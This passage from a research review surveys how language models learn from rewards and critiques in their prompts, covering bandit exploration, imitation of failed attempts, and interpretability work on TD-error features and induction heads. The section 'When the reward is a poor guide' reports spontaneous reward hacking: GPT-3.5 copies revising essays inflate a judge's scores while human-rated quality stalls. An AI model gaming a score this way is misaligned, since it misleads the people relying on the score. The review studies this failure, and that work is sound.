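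Learning from its own successes can also make a model less accurate. Monea and colleagues tried a version of the stochastic procedure that uses less compute by reusing a small set of stored prompts. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one of these prompts became biased toward a single label, and the model then gave that label to every input. Whenever the label happened to be right, the example could be added to the other prompts too, and accuracy eventually collapsed.

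### What the verdicts add

In the two successful procedures, a program outside the model uses the rewards to filter out wrong answers, so every verdict left in the prompt is "correct". The model could learn from such a prompt without using the verdicts.

Monea and colleagues changed the prompt's contents to separate the effects. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, when past rounds were included at random, as in the stochastic procedure.

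| Past rounds in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Failures only | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| All, with every verdict inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| All, with no verdicts | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All, with 10% of verdicts inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| All, with true verdicts | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Successes only | 66.0 | 81.4 |

Monea and colleagues' conclusion that removing or inverting the rewards leaves negligible gains holds for the naive procedure, where accuracy fell in three of those four tests and barely moved in the other, but not for this one. Of the 48.8-point total gain on Banking77, 13.6 points came from the model's own unmarked answers, 15.0 from adding true verdicts, and 20.2 from then deleting the failures. The corresponding gains on CLINC150 were 14.2, 19.4 and 23.2 points.

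The middle figure matters most for learning from feedback, because it is the only one that requires the model to read the verdicts. With 500 test questions, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so the effect is well beyond test noise. The figure may still overstate how much the model learns from reading any one verdict, because a slightly better answer early in a run becomes a success that the model can copy later, and these small advantages accumulate.

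Deleting the failures helped more than marking them as failures. A failure rules out only one of 77 labels for that kind of question, and it also puts a wrong label right after the question, where a model that continues patterns is likely to copy it.

A model could also succeed by using the label names, because "declined transfer" is easy to guess from a question about a declined transfer. Monea and colleagues therefore replaced each name with the word "label" and a number. With the positive-only procedure, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6% over 10,000 rounds, 8,507 of which it answered wrongly. Qwen2.5 7B did better on tasks with fewer labels, reaching 56.4% on NLU and 88.6% on TREC with the stochastic procedure. Accuracy did not improve when the rewards were removed.

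The procedure as a whole needs the reward, since nothing else connects a meaningless label to a question. But that doesn't show that the model uses the reward, because the program had already used it to select the examples.

### Failing to explore

Raising the temperature and shuffling the prompt both add randomness from outside the model. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B chat would explore without such help. It used the multi-armed bandit, which is simpler than a contextual bandit because the situation never changes. In the main version, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%.

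A greedy algorithm always presses the button with the best average so far, so one unlucky payout can make it abandon the best button for good. Two standard algorithms avoid this problem by continuing to explore. Upper confidence bound (UCB) gives a bonus to buttons it has rarely tried, and Thompson sampling chooses each button with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy algorithm. In five of ten runs, it never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. The greedy algorithm did this in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test to 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs got stuck.

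The problem was not visible in the total reward over 100 rounds. GPT-4's median reward with the plain prompt was higher than that of either standard algorithm, because the lucky runs settled on the best button almost at once. High rewards in a short test can therefore come from luck rather than learning.

Some prompts asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button, and a program then picked a button at random according to those probabilities. This caused the opposite failure, in which the model kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never used what it had learned.

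Only one configuration worked. Its prompt included a hint to explore, gave each button's average payout instead of the list of past rounds, and had GPT-4 reason in writing before it chose. Over 200 rounds, 3% of its 40 runs got stuck in the second half, compared with 12% when the prompt contained the raw list. GPT-4 could evidently balance exploration against reward when another program summarized the past rounds for it. All three models date from 2023, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

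The averages would not help with a task like Banking77, where hardly any question comes up twice. Monea and colleagues' random prompts avoid this problem but leave exploration to chance.

### Retrying one problem with scores

Another version of the setting keeps the input fixed. The model attempts the same problem again and again, and the prompt collects its attempts and their scores. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, make the strongest case that this amounts to reinforcement learning. (They are a different team from the Song and colleagues who trained a model to predict critiques.)

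The prompt contains all previous attempts, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number, and then an instruction. In the main version, the instruction alternates between asking for an attempt completely different from every earlier one and asking for one that will score higher. In another version, the model chooses which of the two to do.

In the Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored each step by how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. Scoring each step also shows where an attempt went wrong. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step, 10 − 4 = 6, scored 3, the maximum, because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 was still possible. The second step, 13 − 6 = 7, scored 0 because it left only 7 and 9, which can't make 24.

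GPT-4.1 mini played ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science experiments that awards points for completing parts of a task. The table shows the share of Game of 24 problems solved by any attempt so far and the average of the best ScienceWorld scores so far.

| Method | Game of 24 (50 attempts) | ScienceWorld (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its attempts) | 44% | 74 |
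| Self-Refine (the model criticizes and revises its answer) | 47% | 83 |
| Attempts with scores, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |

The gain over independent attempts most likely comes from the extra computation used to judge each step separately, which is easier than planning the whole solution. Extra tries can't explain the gain, and on the Game of 24 outside information can't either, because GPT-4.1 supplied the scores itself.

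The method also worked with open models and harder problems. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B answered 22.5% of questions correctly without the method, 46.7% with it, and 43.3% with Self-Refine. With Qwen3's long reasoning mode on, Self-Refine did slightly better than the method, at 83.3% compared with 80.0%.

Song and colleagues tested the role of the reward by setting every score to 0 and, separately, by removing the scores and asking only for attempts unlike the earlier ones. Results got worse in both tests, and also when the prompt held only the last three attempts. Neither reward test completely isolates the effect of the reward, because scores of 0 mark every earlier attempt as a failure, and the other test changed the instruction as well as removing the scores. Random or inverted scores would have been a cleaner comparison.

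A further experiment tested whether the model was doing more than searching through what it already knew. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With scores in the prompt, the model kept improving for many rounds and reached 0.59 after 200.

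This is good evidence that the scores supplied information, because the model could hardly have reached the same wording by reflection alone. But recall doesn't penalize extra words, so part of the gain could have come from writing longer abstracts.

### Reinforcement or imitation?

The dispute comes down to what a model does after seeing a bad answer. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the change to the weights is proportional to

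Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where b is usually the average reward. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the answer yᵢ more likely. An answer that scores above average therefore becomes more likely, and one that scores below average becomes less likely. If a model did the same through its prompt, seeing a failure marked as a failure would make it less likely to write that answer again. An imitator would become more likely to repeat anything it was shown.

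In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They gave Qwen3.5-9B ten of its own earlier attempts at a problem, then removed one and measured how much less likely the model was to write that attempt. The table shows how including an attempt changed its log-probability per token, and how often the model reproduced the attempt exactly.

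| Scores in the prompt | Worst attempt: effect | Worst attempt: reproduced | Best attempt: effect | Best attempt: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.416 | 3.1% | +0.162 | 1.8% |
| True scores | +0.360 | 2.5% | +0.173 | 3.0% |
| That attempt's score inverted | +0.474 | 3.0% | +0.145 | 1.6% |

Every effect is positive, and even the worst attempt became more likely after the model saw it with its low score. The model wrote that attempt only 0.7% of the time when the prompt contained no attempts. We would expect this increase if the model were imitating the attempts in its prompt, whereas REINFORCE would make the worst attempt less likely.

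The scores did work in the right direction, lowering the effect of showing the worst attempt and raising the effect of showing the best. By comparing a scored attempt with an unscored one, Kwon and colleagues estimate that the score has about 14% as much influence as showing the attempt. For the worst attempt, the gap between a true score and an inverted one is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing it. The best attempt also appeared almost twice as often with its true score as with an inverted one, so the model was not ignoring the scores.

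Some other changes to the prompt had larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction had almost no effect; it still reproduced one of its ten earlier attempts about 30% of the time. It seems safer to show a model a written summary of what went wrong than the failed attempts themselves, since replacing the attempts with a summary lowered the rate to about 12%, below the 16.3% that occurred with nothing in the prompt.

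Kwon and colleagues also measured task success over 50 rounds of programming or 10 rounds of ScienceWorld. Qwen3.5-9B improved about as much with random scores or no scores as with true scores. With inverted scores, it did slightly worse on the programming tasks but still clearly better than with independent attempts.

Kwon and colleagues gave six models five fixed attempts at each problem and compared true, random and inverted scores. True scores beat independent attempts and both kinds of false score in only 14 of 360 pairings of a model with a problem. That count is a poor measure of whether the reward mattered, because they counted ties as evidence that it did not. True scores beat independent attempts in 147 pairings. If the scores had no effect and ties were rare, true scores would also beat both kinds of false score in about a third of these by chance, or roughly 49. The actual figure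 is so much lower that many of the comparisons must have been ties.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) provides evidence that models do use rewards written in the prompt. Models rewrote prompts for a reading-comprehension test and a set of mathematics problems, and each rewrite was scored on how well it worked. When the prompt included eight scored rewrites, those with higher scores gained more probability. The rank correlation between score and gain ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 across five open models, and it fell to about zero when the scores were shuffled.

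Kaneko and Baldwin take the drop in correlation as proof that the displayed numbers caused the effect. This conclusion follows if the correlation in the shuffled test was still calculated with the true scores. If it was calculated with the shuffled scores, a drop to zero would mean the opposite, because the correlation would have stayed high if the model had followed the displayed numbers.

Even on the favourable reading, the result is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' findings. A rank correlation shows that better-scored answers gain more probability than worse-scored ones, but the worse ones may still gain some. If every answer in the prompt becomes more likely and the good ones slightly more so, the correlation can be high even though most of the increase comes from imitation.

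The reward had a larger effect in Monea and colleagues' experiments than in Kwon and colleagues', probably because the tasks differed. A label that is right for one customer's question is likely to be right for similar questions, so the model can use feedback from one round in others. But a model that learns its program passed 40% of its tests still has almost no information about which line to change. A more capable model might work that out, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently did in Yen and colleagues' coding tests. The models Kwon and colleagues tested had at most 9 billion parameters, except for some small and mid-range commercial models whose sizes are not public.

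Monea and colleagues defend the term "reinforcement learning" because their model has to discover correct answers, whereas in ordinary in-context learning an expert supplies them. The term fairly describes the whole loop, in which a model guesses, a program checks the guesses, and the correct ones return to the prompt. Within that loop, however, the model mostly imitates, with a real but smaller response to the program's verdicts. Song and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify an earlier method, which keeps only the top-scoring attempts, as closer to supervised learning.

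The positive-only procedure should work at least partly for base models, because it requires little more than learning from correct examples, which they do well. They may not benefit from failures, since even instruction-tuned models often performed better when failures were left out of the prompt.

### When the reward is a poor guide

In most of these experiments the reward was accurate, because a program checked the answer against the correct label or ran the tests. But often the only available score comes from another language model, and a higher score may not mean a better answer. Training against such a score can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

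Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that reward hacking can happen without any training. They started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 commented on each essay and scored it out of 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, three human readers scored each version on the same criteria, without knowing which version it was.

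The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which improved little and fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores rose steadily. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose toward the end.

The gap was large when the author and the judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When one had access to more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way, so the author makes changes that only the judge rates as improvements.

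A third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without access to the history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that the judge's standards drifted as the conversation went on. If the author had instead found a kind of writing that GPT-3.5 overrates in general, the third copy should have overrated it too. If the standards did drift, starting a new conversation for every score should remove much of the problem. Song and colleagues' judge for creative writing worked in roughly this way, comparing each new text with the same reference passage without access to earlier attempts.

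## What the network computes when it reads feedback

The experiments with rewards in the prompt recorded only what models wrote, and an imitator can write much the same answers as a model that learns from rewards. We might be able to distinguish the two by examining the calculations inside the network. Because the weights stay fixed, a comment can affect the answer only through the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the prompt.

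Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 in Llama 3 70B). The vector passes through a stack of blocks, or layers (80 in that model), and each block adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The total after the last block determines the probabilities for the next token.

Inside a block, attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). It adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

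Some researchers choose a transformer's weights by hand and prove that, with those weights, it would learn from feedback. Others measure what happens inside a model trained on text. A proof shows that a transformer can implement a method, but a trained model may have learned a different method or none.

### Gradient descent with fixed weights

In gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, a program repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A transformer can imitate this without changing its own weights, by treating the examples in its prompt as training data for a much simpler model. Von Oswald and colleagues showed this in 2022 for linear regression, where the simple model predicts Wx for an input x, and W is a table of numbers. One step of gradient descent on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the prediction for a new input x by

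η Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x),

where η is the step size. Each example contributes its error, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Attention heads already compute weighted sums, so a single head is enough, provided it is a simplified "linear" head without the softmax.

The method needs correct answers. If yᵢ is a rejected attempt, the same rule pulls the prediction toward it, as imitation would.

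Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the Wang team that built MINT) extended the idea to answers that may be wrong but come with rewards, in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*. Their prompt consists of triples (x, yᵢ, rᵢ) of input, answer and reward, all with the same x, as when a model retries one problem. In this section, y₁ is the better of two earlier answers, not a revision.

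They use the Bradley–Terry loss, which is also common in preference training:

L = −log [ exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖Wx − yⱼ‖²) ].

Here ‖·‖² is a squared distance, so the loss is small when the current guess Wx is much closer to the better answer than to the worse one. If x has length 1, a step of gradient descent on W has the same effect on the loss as replacing every stored answer with

yᵢ′ = yᵢ − 2ηy₁ + 2η Σⱼ βⱼyⱼ,

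where βⱼ = exp(−‖Wx − yⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖Wx − yₖ‖²). The weights β add up to 1 and are larger for answers close to the current guess.

The loss depends only on the distances between the guess and the answers, so shifting every answer one way is equivalent to shifting the guess the other way. The formula subtracts the better answer because it describes the shift in the answers. The equivalent shift in the guess is 2η(y₁ − Σⱼ βⱼyⱼ), which moves it toward the better answer and away from the worse one.

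The table shows the update for three starting guesses when the better answer is 2, the worse answer is 1, and η is 0.1.

| | Guess equals the worse answer | Guess is halfway | Guess equals the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current guess | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| β for the better answer | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| β for the worse answer | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Weighted average of the answers | 1.27 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
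| Change: 0.2 × (2 − average) | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| New guess | 1.15 | 1.60 | 2.05 |

The step is largest when the guess matches the rejected answer. In the last column the guess moves past 2, because the rewards show only that 2 is better than 1, which would also be true if the right answer were 3. With only these two answers, the guess would never settle, even after repeated steps. A third answer of 3 with a low reward would limit how far the guess moves. An imitator that averaged the answers in its prompt would stay between 1 and 2, so this construction does learn from the failure.

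### How two attention heads do it

Wang and colleagues prove that one attention layer with two heads can carry out the update. One head selects the best-rewarded answer by scoring each answer as its reward multiplied by a large constant. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 and a constant of 10, the softmax gives the better answer, y₁, 99.3% of the weight, so the head's output is almost exactly y₁. With a constant of 1, the better answer would get only 62%.

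The other head averages all the answers. It scores each answer by −‖Wx − yⱼ‖², so the softmax produces exactly the weights β. The layer multiplies the selected answer by −2η and the average by +2η, and the residual stream adds both to every stored answer. When the guess is 1, this adds −0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.27 ≈ −0.15. The stored answers 2 and 1 become 1.85 and 0.85, which are as far from 1 as the original answers are from 1.15.

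With more than two answers, the loss must account for the full ranking. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all N answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. Its gradient has N − 1 terms, each of which compares the best remaining answer with a weighted average of all those remaining. A softmax can easily select the answer with the highest reward but has no simple way to select the answer with the third highest.

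Wang and colleagues solve this by stacking N − 1 blocks for N answers. Each block computes one term of the gradient and then excludes the current best answer from later blocks. To do this, a third attention head subtracts the highest reward from all the rewards, which leaves the best answer with a reward of zero. The feed-forward network detects the zero and lowers that answer's reward so far that the next block selects the runner-up. The network also moves a working copy of the answer so far away that its weight in later averages is almost zero.

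### What the proof leaves open

The theorem states that suitable weights exist, with the step size η and the starting table W built into them. Each position in the sequence holds a complete triple of task, attempt and comment. In ordinary text these are spread over many tokens, so earlier blocks would have to gather them first. The task is linear, and the feedback is a single number, but the construction uses only its rank.

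Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on the task, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 20 blocks and three heads per block. For each problem they drew a random table W\* and a random input x of five numbers. They drew each reward rᵢ between 0 and 1 and made the answer a mixture of the truth and random noise:

yᵢ = rᵢW\*x + (1 − rᵢ)Wᵢ⁻x,

where Wᵢ⁻ is a new random table for every answer. The network's error fell as it saw more answers. Explicit gradient descent on the Plackett–Luce loss did better when there were few answers, and the network did slightly better once there were about 14. When the researchers replaced some of the rewards with random numbers, both methods got worse, and a high replacement rate raised the error a great deal.

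Removing either the softmax or the feed-forward networks left the model hardly able to do the task. Five blocks were far too few, and using more than 15 helped little. Models with three, four or six attention heads did about equally well, but one with a single head did poorly.

These results support the theory less strongly than Wang and colleagues conclude. The construction uses 19 blocks for 20 answers, but the trained network achieved most of its performance with only about 15. They kept every head at 32 numbers, so the single-head network was apparently also a third as wide as the three-head one. They also compared errors, not internal calculations. Because the noise in the answers tends to cancel, a network could do well without any gradient descent by averaging the answers and giving more weight to the highly rewarded ones. Above all, this network trained only on these problems, so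 its success is weak evidence of what a model learns from text.

Tests on chat models fit the theory only broadly. Vicuna 7B answered multiple-choice questions about social groups, read a critique of its answer and answered again. Its accuracy fell almost linearly as the researchers made more of the critiques wrong, but any model that reads its critiques would show this. The theory cannot explain why critiques in words worked much better than numerical ones, because it represents every critique by one number.

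### A prediction error in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a known learning signal in a model trained on text. The signal is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between how well an action turned out and how well the learner expected it to turn out. Let Q(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. If the action earns a reward r and leads to situation s′, the error and the update are

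δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ,

where γ discounts later rewards and α is the learning rate. This method is called Q-learning.

One task was a two-step game. The player goes left or right and sees an apple or an orange, then goes left or right again and receives points. Only the second move earns points. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, and a player goes left, sees the apple, goes right and gets 9 points. The error for the second move is 9, which raises the estimate for going right at the apple to 0.9. If the player goes left and sees the apple again in the next game, the first move still earns nothing, but it leads to a situation now worth 0.9. Its error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0 ≈ 0.89, and its estimate rises to about 0.09. Over many games, the estimate for the first move comes to reflect the points that follow it.

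Llama played 100 runs of 30 games each, with random moves in the first seven games of each run. It scored well above chance and often found the best strategy. A Q-learning model predicted its choices better than a version with γ set to 0, which never credits the opening move. The difference in fit was about 5% and was too consistent across runs to be due to chance.

Demircan and colleagues probably used a base model. They describe Llama as "only being trained to predict the next token", and their prompts are plain text without chat formatting. But they never name the checkpoint, and Meta released Llama 3 70B in both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

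To find the signal, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector from the residual stream as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Individual features are usually easier to interpret than the raw numbers. In each block, they searched for the feature that best matched the TD error of a Q-learning program, then set it to zero while Llama did the task to test whether it mattered.

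| Task | What Llama did | Correlation with the TD error | After setting the features to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | chose its own moves | 0.58 (one feature) | scored fewer points |
| 5 × 5 grid with a goal | predicted the moves of a Q-learning program | at least 0.75 (four features) | predicted the moves less well |
| Sequence of linked words | predicted the next word, with no rewards | 0.60 | accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

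In the word task, each of 15 words could be followed by any of four others, chosen at random, so the best possible score was 25%. The TD error in this task concerns which words will come up later, not reward.

The interventions make this much stronger evidence than a correlation alone. In the two-step game, zeroing the feature in block 34 also made Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying it by −10 weakened the match between features in later blocks and both the Q-values and the TD errors. When Demircan and colleagues instead zeroed the feature least related to the TD error, Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning. But that feature may have little to do with the game at all. A fairer control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else relevant, such as the latest number of points.

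Zeroing a feature can also understate its importance, because later parts of a network often compensate for damage to earlier ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this self-repair. In the word task, features matching the TD error reappeared soon after the damaged block.

Only the two-step game tests whether Llama learns from its own rewards. In the grid, Llama watched another learner. Tracking what has surprised a learner helps predict its next move, so predicting text could produce a signal that tracks surprise. Llama predicted the learner's moves better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones.

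Simple copying doesn't explain the results well either. A reviewer suggested that Llama might just repeat what it did in its best game so far, but Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this rule did. On a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, the rule stayed near chance while Llama's predictions improved. Demircan and colleagues also tested a model that repeats frequent past moves, and it fitted worse than chance. This rules out only a crude form of copying, because a repetition model with a freely adjustable strength could never do worse than chance. The researchers suggest adding a tendency to repeat to the Q-learning model in future work.

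The match with Q-learning partly depends on flexible choices in the analysis. For the two-step game, the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four moves because this gave a good fit. A correlation of 0.58 also means the feature and the error share only about a third of their variance. The researchers found similar correlations in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, but did not report the same interventions on those models. Both played the two-step game worse than Llama, so having such features is not enough for a model to use rewards well.

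These findings need not conflict with Kwon and colleagues' evidence that models mostly imitate the attempts in their prompts. "Left" and "right" both appear many times in the record of a game, so copying favours neither very strongly and the reward can determine which one the model chooses. But a long failed program appears only once and the prompt contains no alternative to copy, so the model is more likely to imitate it.

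### Copying the attempt

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues identified attention heads, which they named induction heads, as a likely source of such copying. If "A B" has occurred earlier and the latest token is A, these heads make B more likely to come next. First, a head in an early block adds to each position a record of the token before it. An induction head in a later block then gives most of its attention to positions whose record matches the latest token, and copies the token there.

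In the running example, this copying works against the comment. After "Don't include n", the model begins its revision with `list(range(1, n`. The same tokens occur in the rejected attempt, where ` + 1` comes next, so an induction head would raise the probability of ` + 1` regardless of the comment. The model can revise correctly only if something else outweighs the copying. Researchers have found heads that suppress copying, but nobody appears to have shown that those heads respond to criticism.

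Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the size of the two influences in six small instruction-tuned models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call software tools, such as one that finds a contact. Gumaan compared the log-probability of a faulty call in three prompts. One did not contain the call, one contained it with a neutral acknowledgement, and one contained it with an error message. If a× is the faulty call, C the earlier prompt, o⁰ the neutral reply and o× the error message, then

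copying = log π(a× | C, a×, o⁰) − log π(a× | C),

message = log π(a× | C, a×, o×) − log π(a× | C, a×, o⁰).

On average, having the faulty call in the prompt raised its log-probability by 14.5, and the error message raised it by a further 2.8. Gumaan suggests that the second increase occurs because the message names the tool and the faulty argument again. The correct call shares most of its tokens with the faulty one, so its log-probability also rose, but only by 4.3. With greedy decoding, the models produced the exact faulty call in 19% of cases, compared with none before it appeared in the prompt.

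On a program-repair task, real Python error messages made the faulty program slightly less likely, but the models' tendency to copy it had a much stronger effect. When Gumaan replaced the program with a short description of what had gone wrong, the faulty program became less likely than it had been before the attempt. So even these small models could make some use of the diagnosis once there was no failed text to copy. Induction heads would produce this pattern, but the measurements are of output probabilities and don't show that these heads are responsible. Written summaries also reduced repetition in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

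### Representing the task

A model also needs some way to represent what the comment asks for. One candidate comes from research on learning from examples, where the network appears to condense the examples in a prompt into a single vector that represents the task, such as translating into French. Hendel and colleagues called these task vectors in 2023, and Todd and colleagues described closely related function vectors the same year. When researchers copy such a vector from one prompt and add it to the residual stream for another prompt that contains no examples, the model performs the task. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* reports that a few sparse-autoencoder features can approximate these vectors, and that some of those features are enough on their own to make a model carry out the task.

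A comment might produce a task vector that means something like "stop before the upper limit". The vector would represent, inside the network, what the model inferred about the user's goal, but it would store only the conclusion and not the weighing of alternatives. It would also suit a general instruction better than a comment about a particular attempt, such as "your upper limit is off by one". The experiments on task vectors use examples, so whether criticism also produces them is an open question.

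### Tracing a written correction

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing what a request for revision does inside a network. Six post-trained models completed a sentence, often one with a violent or abusive beginning, and then received the instruction "Revise the previous completion to be clear, respectful, and non-toxic." One revision lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.57 to 0.19. The opposite instruction raised it from 0.02 to 0.78 on harmless sentences.

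For each model, the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of the revision and subtracted the same average for the first answer. They compared this shift with a steering vector, the difference between the average vectors for non-toxic and toxic text. The two pointed in similar directions when the instruction was to remove toxicity and in opposite directions when the instruction was to add toxicity. The match was weaker when the instruction was to be more concise, and random vectors produced almost no match.

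Lee and colleagues then added the average shift to the residual stream for new sentences, without an instruction to revise. In all six models, this made the answers less toxic than the instruction had. They conclude that the instruction works through such steering.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper measured the shift on the answers, and the revised answers contain less toxic language, so their vectors would resemble those of other clean text regardless of how the model came to write it. Adding the shift shows that it can make a model write politely, but not that the instruction relies on it. One could test this by removing the shift's direction while the instruction is in the prompt and checking whether the model still revises. The comparison of strengths is also uneven because the paper reports the best result over several blocks and strengths of the added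 vector.

The instruction was also the same for every sentence. It described a desired quality without identifying what was wrong with a particular answer, so a model could follow it without treating the first answer as a mistake.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested how a model's response to an error depends on who made it. Tsui put the same error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply.

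To look for a cause, Tsui calculated the average difference between the two positions in the residual-stream vector at the last token of the error. Steering Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along this direction made them correct more errors in their own replies. So these chat models represent whose text they are reading, and that representation affects whether they correct errors in it. A person predicting how a conversation continues would also consider who made the mistake and who is speaking next.

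However, neither of Tsui's prompts contains criticism, and they differ in where the error appears as well as in who seems to have written it. In an ordinary exchange, the user objects and the model starts a new reply, which could work quite differently. Adding the word "Wait" after an error removed 89.3% of the gap, apparently through a largely separate mechanism.

No published study appears to have traced a specific written criticism through a base model to the change it causes in the revision. The running example would suit such a test because "Don't include n" and "Don't include 1" differ in one token but require different repairs. The second comment requires a new starting value and leaves ` + 1` in place. Researchers could run a base model on both prompts and, one block at a time, replace the vectors over one comment with those from the other. The blocks where this changes the probability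 of ` + 1` would show how far the network had processed the comment before passing its content on. Repeating the test without the attempt would separate the effect of criticism from that of plain instruction, and switching off the induction heads would show how much of the model's failure to make the requested change came from copying.

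## How the ability grows with model size and pretraining

Only the largest base GPT-3 model was any good at removing words named in the prompt, and in MINT comments helped the largest Llama 2 base model more than the smallest. But larger models are better at almost everything, so they may score higher after feedback only because they write better answers regardless of the comment.

### Explanations and planted mistakes

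In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested base models with between 1 billion and 280 billion parameters on 40 difficult tasks. The prompt contained a few solved examples, and in some conditions a written explanation followed each answer. Explanations helped only the largest model, and the average benefit was modest. They worked better than control texts, which included explanations with their words scrambled, explanations taken from other examples, and true statements that explained nothing. So the largest model was using the link between an example and its explanation. These explanations accompany correct answers to other questions, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn from commentary, not whether it can revise its own attempt.

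Training on more text also makes a base model stronger, and the comparison is cleaner because the network stays the same size. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested 40 checkpoints saved during OLMo 2's pretraining. The models had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had trained on 38 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. None had received supervised or preference training.

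The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and some flawed reasoning, followed by the word "Wait,". They either planted the error, usually by having a stronger model corrupt a correct solution, or used the checkpoint's own failed reasoning. The problems came from six datasets covering arithmetic, code, logic puzzles and trivia. After one planted error, a 7B checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens continued, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

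Checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of 240 checkpoint-dataset pairs, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. A single success could easily be luck, because the planted-error datasets had 605 to 9,070 problems each and some of the logic puzzles offer only two options. The sets of self-made errors were much smaller (41 to 988 problems), which by itself would lower the second count.

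The correlations with the logarithm of pretraining compute are more informative. The researchers estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Dataset | Planted errors: accuracy | Own errors: accuracy | Own errors: mentions a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and other puzzles) | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predicting a program's input | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
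| CruxEval, predicting a program's output | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (a corrected version) | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

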